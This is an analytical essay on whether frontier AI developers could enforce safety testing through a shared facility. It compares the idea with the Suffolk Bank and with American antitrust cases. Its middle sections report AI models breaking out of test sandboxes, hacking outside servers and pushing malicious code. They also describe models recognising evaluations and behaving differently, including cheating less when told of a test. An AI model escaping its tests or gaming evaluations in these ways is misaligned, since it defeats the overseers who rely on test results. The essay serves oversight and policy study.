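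The talks have therefore produced a plan for standards and possibly a testing service. The published reports do not mention pooled computing power or a scheme for recognising agents.

The companies' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA has something valuable to withhold because the law requires brokers to belong to it. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA can permanently bar a firm from operating. A private Authority, by contrast, could only withdraw its own services and approval.

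Withholding testing would do little to punish a developer that skips tests, because a company that does not want its model examined will hardly mind being turned away. The company would care about losing a certificate that hospitals, banks or governments required before they bought a model. Most of the pressure would then come from those customers, and the testing site would only have to tell them which models had passed.

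Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of all three companies favour a body that can certify compliance and limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. Being able to keep the public away from a dangerous model is a much stronger power than being able to keep a developer out of a testing site. The companies have not explained how a private body would get this power.

### Pooled computing power

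Developers need computing power more than anything else, and a group of them could set some aside for common use. A member might borrow from the pool to finish training a model or to run safety tests that would otherwise compete with its paying customers for capacity. No group of frontier developers appears to run such a pool in late 2026. Developers build their own data centres or rent from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

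Each of these three could put pressure on a developer that rents from it, but if one refused, the developer could go to another, at some cost and delay. Thomas notes that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so a pool that mattered to a large developer would need to be enormous, and its members would be lending scarce machines to their competitors. A smaller company would value the pool more, but the pool would also let it build a more powerful model than it could afford alone, which is a strange result for a safety scheme.

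A pool would nevertheless have an advantage that the other services lack, because a developer halfway through training a model on borrowed machines would be as exposed as a country bank with a large overdraft at the Suffolk. Moving the work could take weeks, and there might be nowhere to move it. The pool's operator could ask for safety test results at that point and expect a prompt answer, although careful developers would foresee this and borrow less.

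### Recognition of AI agents

A seller dealing with an AI agent has much the same difficulty as someone in Boston offered a country bank note, because neither knows who stands behind what they are offered. If an agent tries to book a hotel room, the hotel has to decide whether the agent is really acting for a customer, whether the customer agreed to the price, and who will pay if it books the wrong week. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him.

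Developers could deal with this by jointly vouching for their agents. Each member would attach a digital signature to its agents' requests and promise to cover certain losses. A hotel that joined the scheme would accept every member's agents on the same terms, much as a shopkeeper in Connecticut took a Maine bank's note at par while knowing nothing about the bank. The members could then refuse to recognise agents whose developer had skipped the agreed safety tests. Savarese and Niles want agents to have registered identities and reputations, which would make this easier, but they would judge an agent by its conduct in business.

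Parts of a shared AI facility already exist. The Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, oversees technical standards for agents, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to other software and data sources. It had ten projects by October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AAIF Hits 10 Projects*). That month, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had more than 300 members, with the Royal Bank of Canada and Ant Group among the latest to join. But its standards are open, so a developer excluded from the foundation could still build agents that use the protocol and would lose little beyond influence over the standard.

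Payment companies have more to withhold. Denton reported in September 2025 that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had announced plans to let agents make payments. He argues that payments are a good place to control agents because a few companies handle most payments and can see and block them. His suggestions include registering the accounts that agents use, limiting how much an agent can spend, and preparing to cut agents off in an emergency.

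A spending limit would give a facility the milder penalty it otherwise lacks. The facility could reduce the limit for an untested developer's agents from, say, $500 to $50 a purchase, then to nothing if the developer still refused the tests. The Suffolk also had intermediate steps it could take before refusing a bank's notes altogether.

But the developers do not own the payment networks. A recognition scheme would work only if card companies and large online shops agreed to ask about safety tests, and nothing suggests that they do so now. They lose money when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase, so they have a reason to care about fraud, but they have much less reason to care whether the model behind the agent could help someone make a weapon.

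A refused developer could also get around the scheme. Its agent could fill a shopping basket and leave the customer to confirm the purchase, or use the customer's own card in an ordinary web browser and hope that the shop mistook it for a person. Denton also discusses payment in cryptocurrency, but expects most agents to need ordinary money at some point, which would mean going through an exchange that regulators can monitor. These substitutes are less convenient than full recognition, like a banknote accepted only at a discount, but the developer could still keep many of its customers.

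Denton goes further and writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. This seems too strong. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a spending limit probably would not have stopped it. Recognition would be more useful for putting pressure on a developer's income than for containing a dangerous model.

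### When a developer would comply

The following simplified model, made for this comparison, uses invented numbers. Let V be the value of access to the facility and A the value of the best substitute, in the same units. Let C be the developer's net loss from carrying out the agreed tests, including delay. Let p be the chance that the facility discovers a skipped test and shuts the developer out.

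A developer that complies ends up with V − C. One that skips the tests keeps V if it gets away with it and has to make do with A if it does not, so on average it gets (1 − p)V + pA. This is the same as V − p(V − A). Complying is therefore the better choice when

p(V − A) > C.

With V = 100, A = 70, C = 20 and p = 0.9, the expected loss from skipping the tests is 0.9 × (100 − 70) = 27. This is more than the cost of 20, so the developer complies. In the table, one or two of these numbers change at a time.

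| | V | A | p | Expected loss from skipping tests | Cost of tests (C) | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 70 | 0.9 | 27 | 20 | Yes |
| Better substitute | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 18 | 20 | No |
| Better substitute, cheaper tests | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 18 | 15 | Yes |
| Skipped tests harder to detect | 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 18 | 20 | No |

A modest improvement in the substitute is enough to make the scheme fail. Once A reaches 80, better detection cannot fix this, because even if the facility caught every skipped test, the developer would lose 20 whether it skipped the test or complied. Reducing C, the cost of testing, can fix it. A joint testing site may therefore be more useful for lowering C than as something to withhold.

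Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. Suppose the tests delayed a model and cost the company one per cent of a quarter's revenue, or $170 million. If the facility had a 90 per cent chance of catching the company skipping the tests, the threat of a quarter's exclusion would work only if access were worth at least $189 million more than the best substitute over that quarter. If exclusion lasted a year, the advantage would need to be about $47 million a quarter. A longer exclusion therefore makes the threat of losing a modest service more persuasive, provided the developer believes that its competitors will keep it out for that long.

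A company of this size could buy most of what a facility offered. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms on a budget of $1.3 billion, about what Anthropic took in each week that quarter. No developer would accept tests that cost it $170 million to keep a service it could replace for $50 million. Losing access to a testing site would therefore probably not be a serious threat to the largest companies, unless the site offered a certificate that customers trusted more than a private one.

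Money helps a developer less when a service depends on who else belongs to it. A developer can hire people to look for jailbreaks, but it cannot buy the ones that six competitors have found and shared only with each other, and it cannot easily buy acceptance from thousands of online shops. Excluded developers might still build a substitute together, as the country banks did with the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and the facility would then lose its leverage over all of them at once.

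### Demanding payment and withholding a benefit

The Suffolk could put pressure on a bank that wanted nothing from it. In the model's terms, the Worcester Bank had no use for access because it kept its money with a competitor, but the Suffolk could still collect Worcester's notes and demand coin for them. Worcester could have escaped these demands only by giving up issuing notes, which were a large part of its business.

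An AI developer issues nothing that a shared facility could collect and present for payment, so the facility can only threaten to withhold its service, which won't hurt a developer that can manage without it. The Suffolk could also begin without anyone's consent, by buying notes in the market, whereas a facility has to build something developers want before it can threaten to withhold it.

Withholding a benefit can be at least as effective as demanding payment. The bank in South Royalton, Vermont, resisted the demand for coin and gave in only when the Suffolk stopped taking its notes. Many banks also kept their accounts during the suspension of 1837, when the Suffolk could not demand coin. These banks stood to lose the acceptance of their own product, their notes, by people they had never met. Of the four services, recognition of agents comes closest to this benefit, but developers would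 also need the most help from other industries to provide it.

The Suffolk also had its own money at risk, and a facility would not. It lent heavily to the banks it policed, so it lost money if it was too lenient with a bad one. If a facility admitted an unsafe developer whose model then caused a disaster, the victims would bear most of the loss, and the operator would already have collected its fees. The Frontier Model Forum depends on fees from its member firms, and their representatives sit on its board, so it would lose money and probably some goodwill if it expelled a member.

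A disaster at one member company could bring lawsuits, hostile customers and strict laws on all the members, which gives them some reason to watch each other. But it gives any one member only a weak reason to propose expelling another, because all the members would share the benefit, while the expelled company would be angry at whoever proposed it.

A facility could deliberately take on some risk by insuring its members against claims. It would then have a reason to examine their models carefully and charge more for risky ones. But insurance has limits when the possible damage is very large. Thomas points out that the pool of private insurers for American nuclear power offers policies of only $500 million, with the government providing another layer above that. An AI facility with similar cover would have a strong incentive to prevent the first $500 million of damage but hardly any to prevent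 damage beyond that.

### The developers left outside

Developers that skip safety tests have the models that most need testing. If the facility shuts such a developer out, the facility's experts never see its models, and the developer stops hearing about jailbreaks and break-ins that members know about. That puts the developer's users and the public in more danger than before. Clearing houses may have had a similar effect, since Jaremski's estimates suggest that non-member banks became more likely to close once their city had a clearing house.

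The objection is strong against withholding warnings and tests, but much weaker against withholding the other services. If shops turn away an untested agent, or a pool refuses to lend it computing power, its developer still knows as much about the risks as before, and the agent may be able to do less harm. A facility could therefore keep the services that protect the public open to everyone and reserve the commercially valuable ones for developers that have done the tests.

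The Suffolk worked partly in this way. It took a bank's notes whether or not the bank left a permanent deposit, but let only account holders pay with other banks' notes. Taking the notes of banks without accounts did not weaken its power over them, because each note gave it another claim on the bank that issued it. An AI facility that gave away its warnings would have less to withhold, and in late 2026 warnings are nearly all that developers have to share.

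The Forum seems to be moving towards openness anyway. In February 2026 it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. This is probably the right choice, since withholding warnings puts so little commercial pressure on companies that the Forum would lose hardly any leverage by sharing them.

A facility open to every developer would still have to withhold some information, because a collection of working jailbreaks is useful to criminals and a company that is careless about testing may be careless about secrets too. The Forum could tell an outsider about a weakness in the outsider's own model and hold back the rest. It has already arranged for researchers at the other member companies to be notified when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats. A similar message to an untested developer would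 describe the fault and how to block it, but leave out the full set of prompts that members use to search for other faults. The Forum would have no way to make the developer act on the message.

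## Whether safety testing can be checked as redemption was

A facility that shuts out developers for skipping safety tests needs a way to find out who skipped them. The Suffolk Bank rarely had difficulty telling whether a bank redeemed its notes, because it presented the notes to that bank and saw whether it paid.

An AI facility would first have to decide whether to ask a developer to show that somebody had run the agreed safety tests, that an independent tester had run them properly, or that the model had passed. In late 2026 a developer can fairly easily prove that a test took place, but it is very hard to prove that a good result means the model is safe.

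### Redemption as a test

Every bank printed much the same promise on its notes, so the Suffolk did not have to invent a standard or persuade anyone to accept it. Checking took little effort and, from 1831, happened daily, so a bank had to cover its notes every day.

The Suffolk's clerks also made few mistakes. In 1846 William Grubb, who ran the department that counted the notes, handed over the worthless ones it had accepted since 1836. Whitney lists $2,442 of counterfeits, altered notes, notes of failed banks and similar items, or about $244 a year. At the volume of 1841, that is roughly two dollars in every million the Suffolk received. Grubb had a strong reason to be careful, because his contract made him pay for bad notes. When his clerks took $1,040 of Windsor Bank notes against instructions, the directors charged him for those as well.

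Banks did cheat on another kind of check, the Bank Commissioner's count of a new bank's coin. The new banks borrowed coin for a day, and because the Commissioner left it in the vault after counting it, they could return it. Borrowing $50,000 overnight at six per cent a year cost about $8. The Suffolk's messenger took the coin away, so a bank that borrowed $50,000 to pay him still owed the lender $50,000 the next day.

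A bank could put off trouble for a long time by borrowing, often from the Suffolk itself. It could also redeem its notes promptly while its loans were going bad. Redemption was a very good test of whether a bank could pay that day, but a much weaker test of whether it could pay a year later.

Most safety tests are more like the commissioner's visit. The tester examines the model and returns it, and the developer gives up only time and some computing power.

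### Proof that somebody ran the tests

To prove that a test took place, a developer could provide a dated record of the version tested, the tasks and the transcripts, which show what the model was told and what it did. If the facility ran the test on its own computers, it would already have this record. A developer that missed the deadline would have failed as clearly as a bank that had not paid by closing time.

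A complete record can be accurate, as the commissioner's count was, and still be very weak evidence that a model is safe. The developer might have tested an early version and sold a later one, or run a test only once when it needed many runs. The facility could deal with much of this by specifying the version and the number of runs, and by requiring new tests after any major change to the model.

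It would be harder to make sure that anyone had read the results properly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

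Anthropic searched hard and still missed one case. A facility could confirm that a developer had kept its transcripts, but not that the developer had found everything important in them. The fourth case was discovered because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

### What counts as an independent tester

To judge a tester's independence, the facility would need to know who pays the tester, what it was allowed to see and whether the developer could stop it from publishing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar conditions for evaluators, who need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

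METR worked under several arrangements in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. None of the four could veto the published report, but until a company approved the release of its own information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions.

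METR had much less information for another review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but did neither.

By the time that review came out, Anthropic had agreed to go further. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, but it can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to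 rely on METR's judgement.

A rule that required only "an independent review" would treat all of these as equal. A better rule would require the facility to check whether the tester had access to the model itself, whether it owned shares in the developer and whether it was free to publish its conclusions. The facility could check each of these in the contract.

### Whether the tester did it properly

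Good testers make mistakes. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once set a hacking test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's systems.

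UK AISI, one of the most experienced testers in the world, had studied more than thirty frontier systems in two years by the end of 2025, or about fifteen a year. That is enough to cover the leading developers' main releases, but far less than the Suffolk's daily check on three hundred banks.

Little published evidence shows how often two testers reach the same verdict on a model. One useful case began in July 2026, when UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In some runs the model went outside the simulation, and in the worst one it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute and Anthropic then investigated separately. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but they disagreed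 about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being tested.

A facility would have to settle that question before it could admit a developer based on the newer results, and two capable testers looking at the same behaviour had not settled it.

Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a pilot exercise in 2025. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing helps a company find faults its own staff tend to overlook. That seems right, but a competitor should not have the final say on access, since it might win the customers of any developer whose model it failed.

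### Choosing a pass mark

A pass mark requiring that nobody can get past a model's safeguards would exclude everyone. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

The safeguards had improved a great deal, however. The institute's testers had needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works generally) in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one. A facility could require, for example, that a model withstand five hours of testing. But the time depends on the testers as well as the model, so a model that passed this year might fail next year, unchanged, if a more skilful team tested it.

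Test results also vary by chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of the institute's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. At that rate, if the runs were independent, a tester would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no such actions in one run, 31 per cent in five and 10 per cent in ten. Repeated checks cost the Suffolk almost nothing because more notes arrived every day, but a safety tester has to pay for each extra run.

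### Models that recognise a test

Extra runs help much less if the model recognises the test every time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

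A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

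Two pieces of research from November 2026 suggest that the change can occur in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a sentence at the start of the instructions telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

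However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

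The findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence contained both the announcement of a test and the information that it measured behaviour, which was a strong hint about its purpose. Either way, a facility could not correct for the problem by lowering every score a little, since some models may look safer in a test than they are, and others may look less safe because they have misunderstood what the tester wants.

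This makes it hard to know what to do about a bad result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They are surely right that a developer should not be able to dismiss such a result. But given what Hsu and Arnesen found, one bad result is a better reason for more testing than for exclusion.

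The problem is also spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

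### What test errors would do to a rule of exclusion

Suppose a facility has twenty developers, four of them unsafe. Its test catches 75 per cent of unsafe developers and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the facility will admit one unsafe developer and refuse the other three, along with 1.6 of the sixteen safe ones.

The test reduces the share of unsafe developers from 20 per cent of applicants to about 6 per cent of those admitted, but more than a third of the developers who fail it are safe. Testing everyone twice changes the balance between admitting unsafe developers and refusing safe ones.

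| The facility refuses a developer that | Unsafe developers refused | Safe developers refused | Unsafe developers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single test | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Fails both of two tests | 2.25 | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| Fails either of two tests | 3.75 | 3.04 | 0.25 |

If the facility refuses only developers that fail both tests, it hardly ever refuses a safe one, but it admits nearly twice as many unsafe ones. If it refuses any developer that fails either test, it admits almost no unsafe ones but turns away three safe ones. The table also assumes that the two tests go wrong independently, which is probably false, because a model that recognised the first test might well recognise the second.

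The share of refusals that are mistaken rises as the industry gets safer. If only one of the twenty developers were unsafe, a facility relying on a single test would refuse, on average, 0.75 unsafe developers and 1.9 safe ones, so about seven refusals in ten would be wrong. A real facility would also have far fewer than twenty members. A wrongly refused member might be one of the largest companies in the world, and it would certainly appeal and probably sue.

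These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. To measure them, a tester would need many models already known to be safe or unsafe in real use. The Suffolk learned it had misjudged a bank when the bank failed. But a model that passes a test and does no harm for a year may be safe, or it may not yet have been in a situation where it would do harm.

### The condition that could justify exclusion now

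A facility could reasonably exclude a developer today for failing to show that the version it sells has undergone the agreed tests. This requirement is the closest equivalent to redemption because honest people would rarely disagree about whether a developer has met it, and an excluded developer can meet it by having its model tested. It also comes closest to the objective criteria that competition law is likely to require.

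The facility could add the factual part of independence by requiring an outside tester that owns no shares in the developer, works on the model itself and can publish its conclusions. The leading companies could hardly call this unreasonable. Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The main obstacle may be a shortage of testers, and it would be unfair to exclude a small developer because a tester such as METR had no one to send.

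The quality of a tester's work is a matter of judgement, so the facility should exclude a developer for poor testing only when the fault is gross, such as a test that was impossible to solve. It should not yet exclude anyone for a failing score, which could instead lead to further tests or a temporary limit on what the developer's agents may spend.

This is a serious drawback, because a developer could take every test, get alarming results and keep its access. The Suffolk required a bank to pay out coin, not just to prove that somebody had asked for it. If the tester publishes its conclusions, the developer's customers and the government can at least act on them, even though the facility does not.

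## When American antitrust law forbids competitors to refuse access

The Suffolk Bank never had to defend its system against an antitrust claim. It gave up regular clearing in 1858, and Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, until 1890. If frontier developers refused a competitor access to a shared facility today, the competitor could sue them, even if they had asked only for proof that someone had run the agreed safety tests. Much would depend on whether one company had decided to refuse or several had decided together.

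### Agreements, monopolies and two legal tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so it applies only to agreements between at least two independent parties. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or trying to. A single company can violate it, but only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it, and only by shutting out competitors in some way other than selling a better or cheaper product.

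Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade. A baker who promises all of Tuesday's bread to one hotel, for example, can't sell it to another. Judges therefore read section 1 as a ban on unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality in a market where the defendants have power. The defendants must then show that it benefited competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a substantially less harmful way.

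The per se rule covers agreements that almost never do any good, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. Two bakers who agree to charge at least $5 a loaf have broken the law even if $5 is a fair price and they spend the money on cleaner ovens. Lawyers fight over which test applies because defendants cannot offer a justification under the per se rule, while plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases. A private plaintiff that wins under either test collects three times its losses.

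Competitors cannot avoid section 1 by setting up a company to make the decision for them. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the league's thirty-two teams licensed their logos through a jointly run company, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to make caps with the logos. A cap maker that had lost its licence sued. The teams replied that the licensing company was a single business and could not conspire with itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the teams were separate businesses that competed with one another, including in selling caps. Each team still had its own interests even when they decided together.

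If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI owned a testing site and their representatives voted to exclude a fourth developer, a court would almost certainly treat the vote as an agreement among three competitors. The vote would then fall under section 1, but that alone would not make it illegal.

### Facilities that competitors need

By 1912 a company owned by fourteen railways controlled the railway bridges over the Mississippi at St. Louis, the ferry and the terminals on both banks. Twenty-four lines met at the city, and none could pass through it without using the company's property. Another railway could join only if every owner consented. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association*, the government asked the Supreme Court to break up the company. The Court saw the value of a single terminal system, so it instead ordered the owners to admit any railway that applied, on "a plane of equality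 in respect of benefits and burdens", and to let railways that did not want to become owners use the tracks on reasonable terms.

The Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, was easier to do without because it had competitors. A newspaper that did not compete with any member could join easily. If a member objected to a competitor's application, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members and make a large payment, which was more than a million dollars in New York. Members could not sell their news to outsiders.

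The Supreme Court condemned the Associated Press's membership rules in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), although a newspaper could survive without the agency. It was enough that competitors had combined to hinder other competitors. The order still let the agency choose its members, as long as it did not penalize applicants because they would compete with existing members.

This is fairly encouraging for a testing condition. A developer that has tested the model it sells can meet the condition whether or not it competes with the owners. The owners would have to meet it too, and they could not base the entry fee on how much business a newcomer might take from them.

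### When private companies make the rules

In the 1930s, dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild of America jointly refused to supply any shop that sold copied designs. Guild members made more than 60 per cent of the women's garments selling at $10.75 or more wholesale. The Guild sent inspectors to the shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" and would not consider whether the copying was wrong or the rules were reasonable.

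The Guild used its inspectors, hearings and fines to make shops choose between its members and their competitors. Developers might find this decision unsettling, because those sound like features of a well-run safety scheme, but a scheme that only inspected its own members would not force that choice.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned safety tests. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas companies and makers of gas appliances, ran a laboratory that awarded a seal of approval. The association twice refused the seal to Radiant Burners' heater. Radiant claimed that its heater was at least as safe as the approved ones, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. It also claimed that gas companies would not supply gas to customers who used unapproved heaters. The lower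 courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that if Radiant could prove an agreement to refuse the gas, that agreement would be illegal per se.

Customers could not decide for themselves whether to trust the heater, because it was useless without gas. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court treated certification alone much more leniently. The Institute had been slow to certify a maker of oil-well equipment, but buyers could still purchase the equipment, and the court found no illegal restraint. An AI facility would probably run much less legal risk by refusing to certify an untested model than its owners would by agreeing to stop the model from running.

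In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to disconnect the private telephone wires linking them to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas. The Supreme Court wrote in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that a joint refusal like this would normally be illegal per se. The exchange had a possible defence because a federal law required it to police its members, but it lost this defence by giving Silver no notice, explanation or hearing. No federal law gives a group of AI developers a similar duty, so they would start in a worse position than the exchange.

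These cases seemed to make almost any joint refusal illegal per se. The Supreme Court pulled back in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which is probably the most important precedent for a shared facility. About a hundred office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler, and they expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the wholesaler at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, worth around $10,000 a year.

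The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make Pacific's expulsion per se illegal. A wholesaler owned by its customers needs some rules, such as those for checking that members can pay their bills. The expulsion would be per se illegal only if the wholesaler had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Otherwise Pacific had to show actual harm under the rule of reason.

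This creates a problem for a facility that wants to use access as leverage, because a developer with a worse substitute has more to lose from exclusion but also a stronger legal case against it. Suppose access is worth 100 and a private tester is worth 95. The excluded developer loses 5, much as Pacific lost its share of the profits, and a court has little to object to. If the substitute is worth 20, the developer loses 80, which may well be enough to make it test its models, but it can then argue in court that the facility controls something it needs to compete.

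A service can be very valuable to a developer without being essential to competition, and the per se rule does not automatically apply even when the service is essential. The owners would have a much better case if the excluded developer could gain access the next month by having its model tested.

### Public safety as a defence

Developers would want to argue in court that an untested model might help somebody make a biological weapon. That is a good reason to test the model, but it may not be a legal defence.

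The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and make buildings unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. The Court did not need to find that buildings would be safe under price competition, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and defendants could not justify an agreement by proving that competition was harmful.

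*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) applied the same reasoning to information. Insurers wanted to see X-rays before paying for dental work, to check whether patients needed it. A group of dentists that included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson, Indiana, agreed to refuse, claiming that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might deny necessary treatment. The Court condemned the agreement without an elaborate study of the market, though it did not use the per se rule. It rejected the argument that the dentists could withhold information from customers because customers would use it badly.

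In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the governing body of American college sport defended its limits on what colleges could give athletes for their education. It wanted special treatment partly because it was not an ordinary business and served the ideals of amateurism. The Supreme Court unanimously refused. Justice Gorsuch noted that the Court had regularly refused such requests from defendants who said their agreements served "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition", and cited the engineers' case as one example. He said that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress.

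The engineers' case still worries antitrust specialists who think about AI. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views, thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and fears that accepting safety as a justification would lead courts to accept many other social goals. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle genuine cooperation, but warns that industries have long written anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures.

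*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) allows that a judge might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never bought anything from the companies. This distinction is sensible, but an unsafe bridge can also harm people who didn't hire the engineer.

A facility therefore needs a justification based on competition, and it has several. A hospital choosing between two models usually cannot tell which one is safer, so reliable test results let developers compete on safety as well as price. Developers will share more warnings if they know that careless companies cannot get hold of them. An agent scheme is more useful to a shop if every member has met the same standard. The owners could truthfully say all of this without claiming that competition in AI is too dangerous to allow. The dentists' case also suggests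 that a facility should publish its results and let customers decide, where it can do so without revealing anything dangerous.

### Who writes the test

A good justification for testing will not protect the owners if they have rigged the test. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the pipes that protect electrical wires inside buildings. The National Fire Protection Association published a safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. A manufacturer proposed that the code approve plastic pipes as well as steel ones. Steel producers paid for 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the Association and vote as instructed at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

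The steel producers had broken none of the Association's rules, and they argued that they were lawfully trying to influence the governments that would later decide whether to adopt the code. The Supreme Court left them liable for the damage that the private standard had done to plastic pipes in the market. It explained that judges tolerate standards set by competitors because such standards can rest on the "merits of objective expert judgments" and be set through procedures that stop members with a financial stake from biasing them.

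AI tests would be easy to bias in less obvious ways. Suppose the owners of a facility require every developer to be able to withdraw a model from use within an hour of discovering a serious fault. The rule is sensible for safety, but a developer of an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download, cannot recall the copies. If all the owners sell closed models, the rule shuts out a whole class of competitors.

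A court would have trouble deciding from the rule alone whether the owners were worried about safety or about losing sales. So it would look at who drafted the rule, whether outside experts had supported it, and whether the owners had considered an alternative that open-weight developers could meet, such as tougher testing before release.

### When one company refuses alone

American law gives a single company much more freedom. Even a monopolist can usually choose its customers and does not have to help its competitors.

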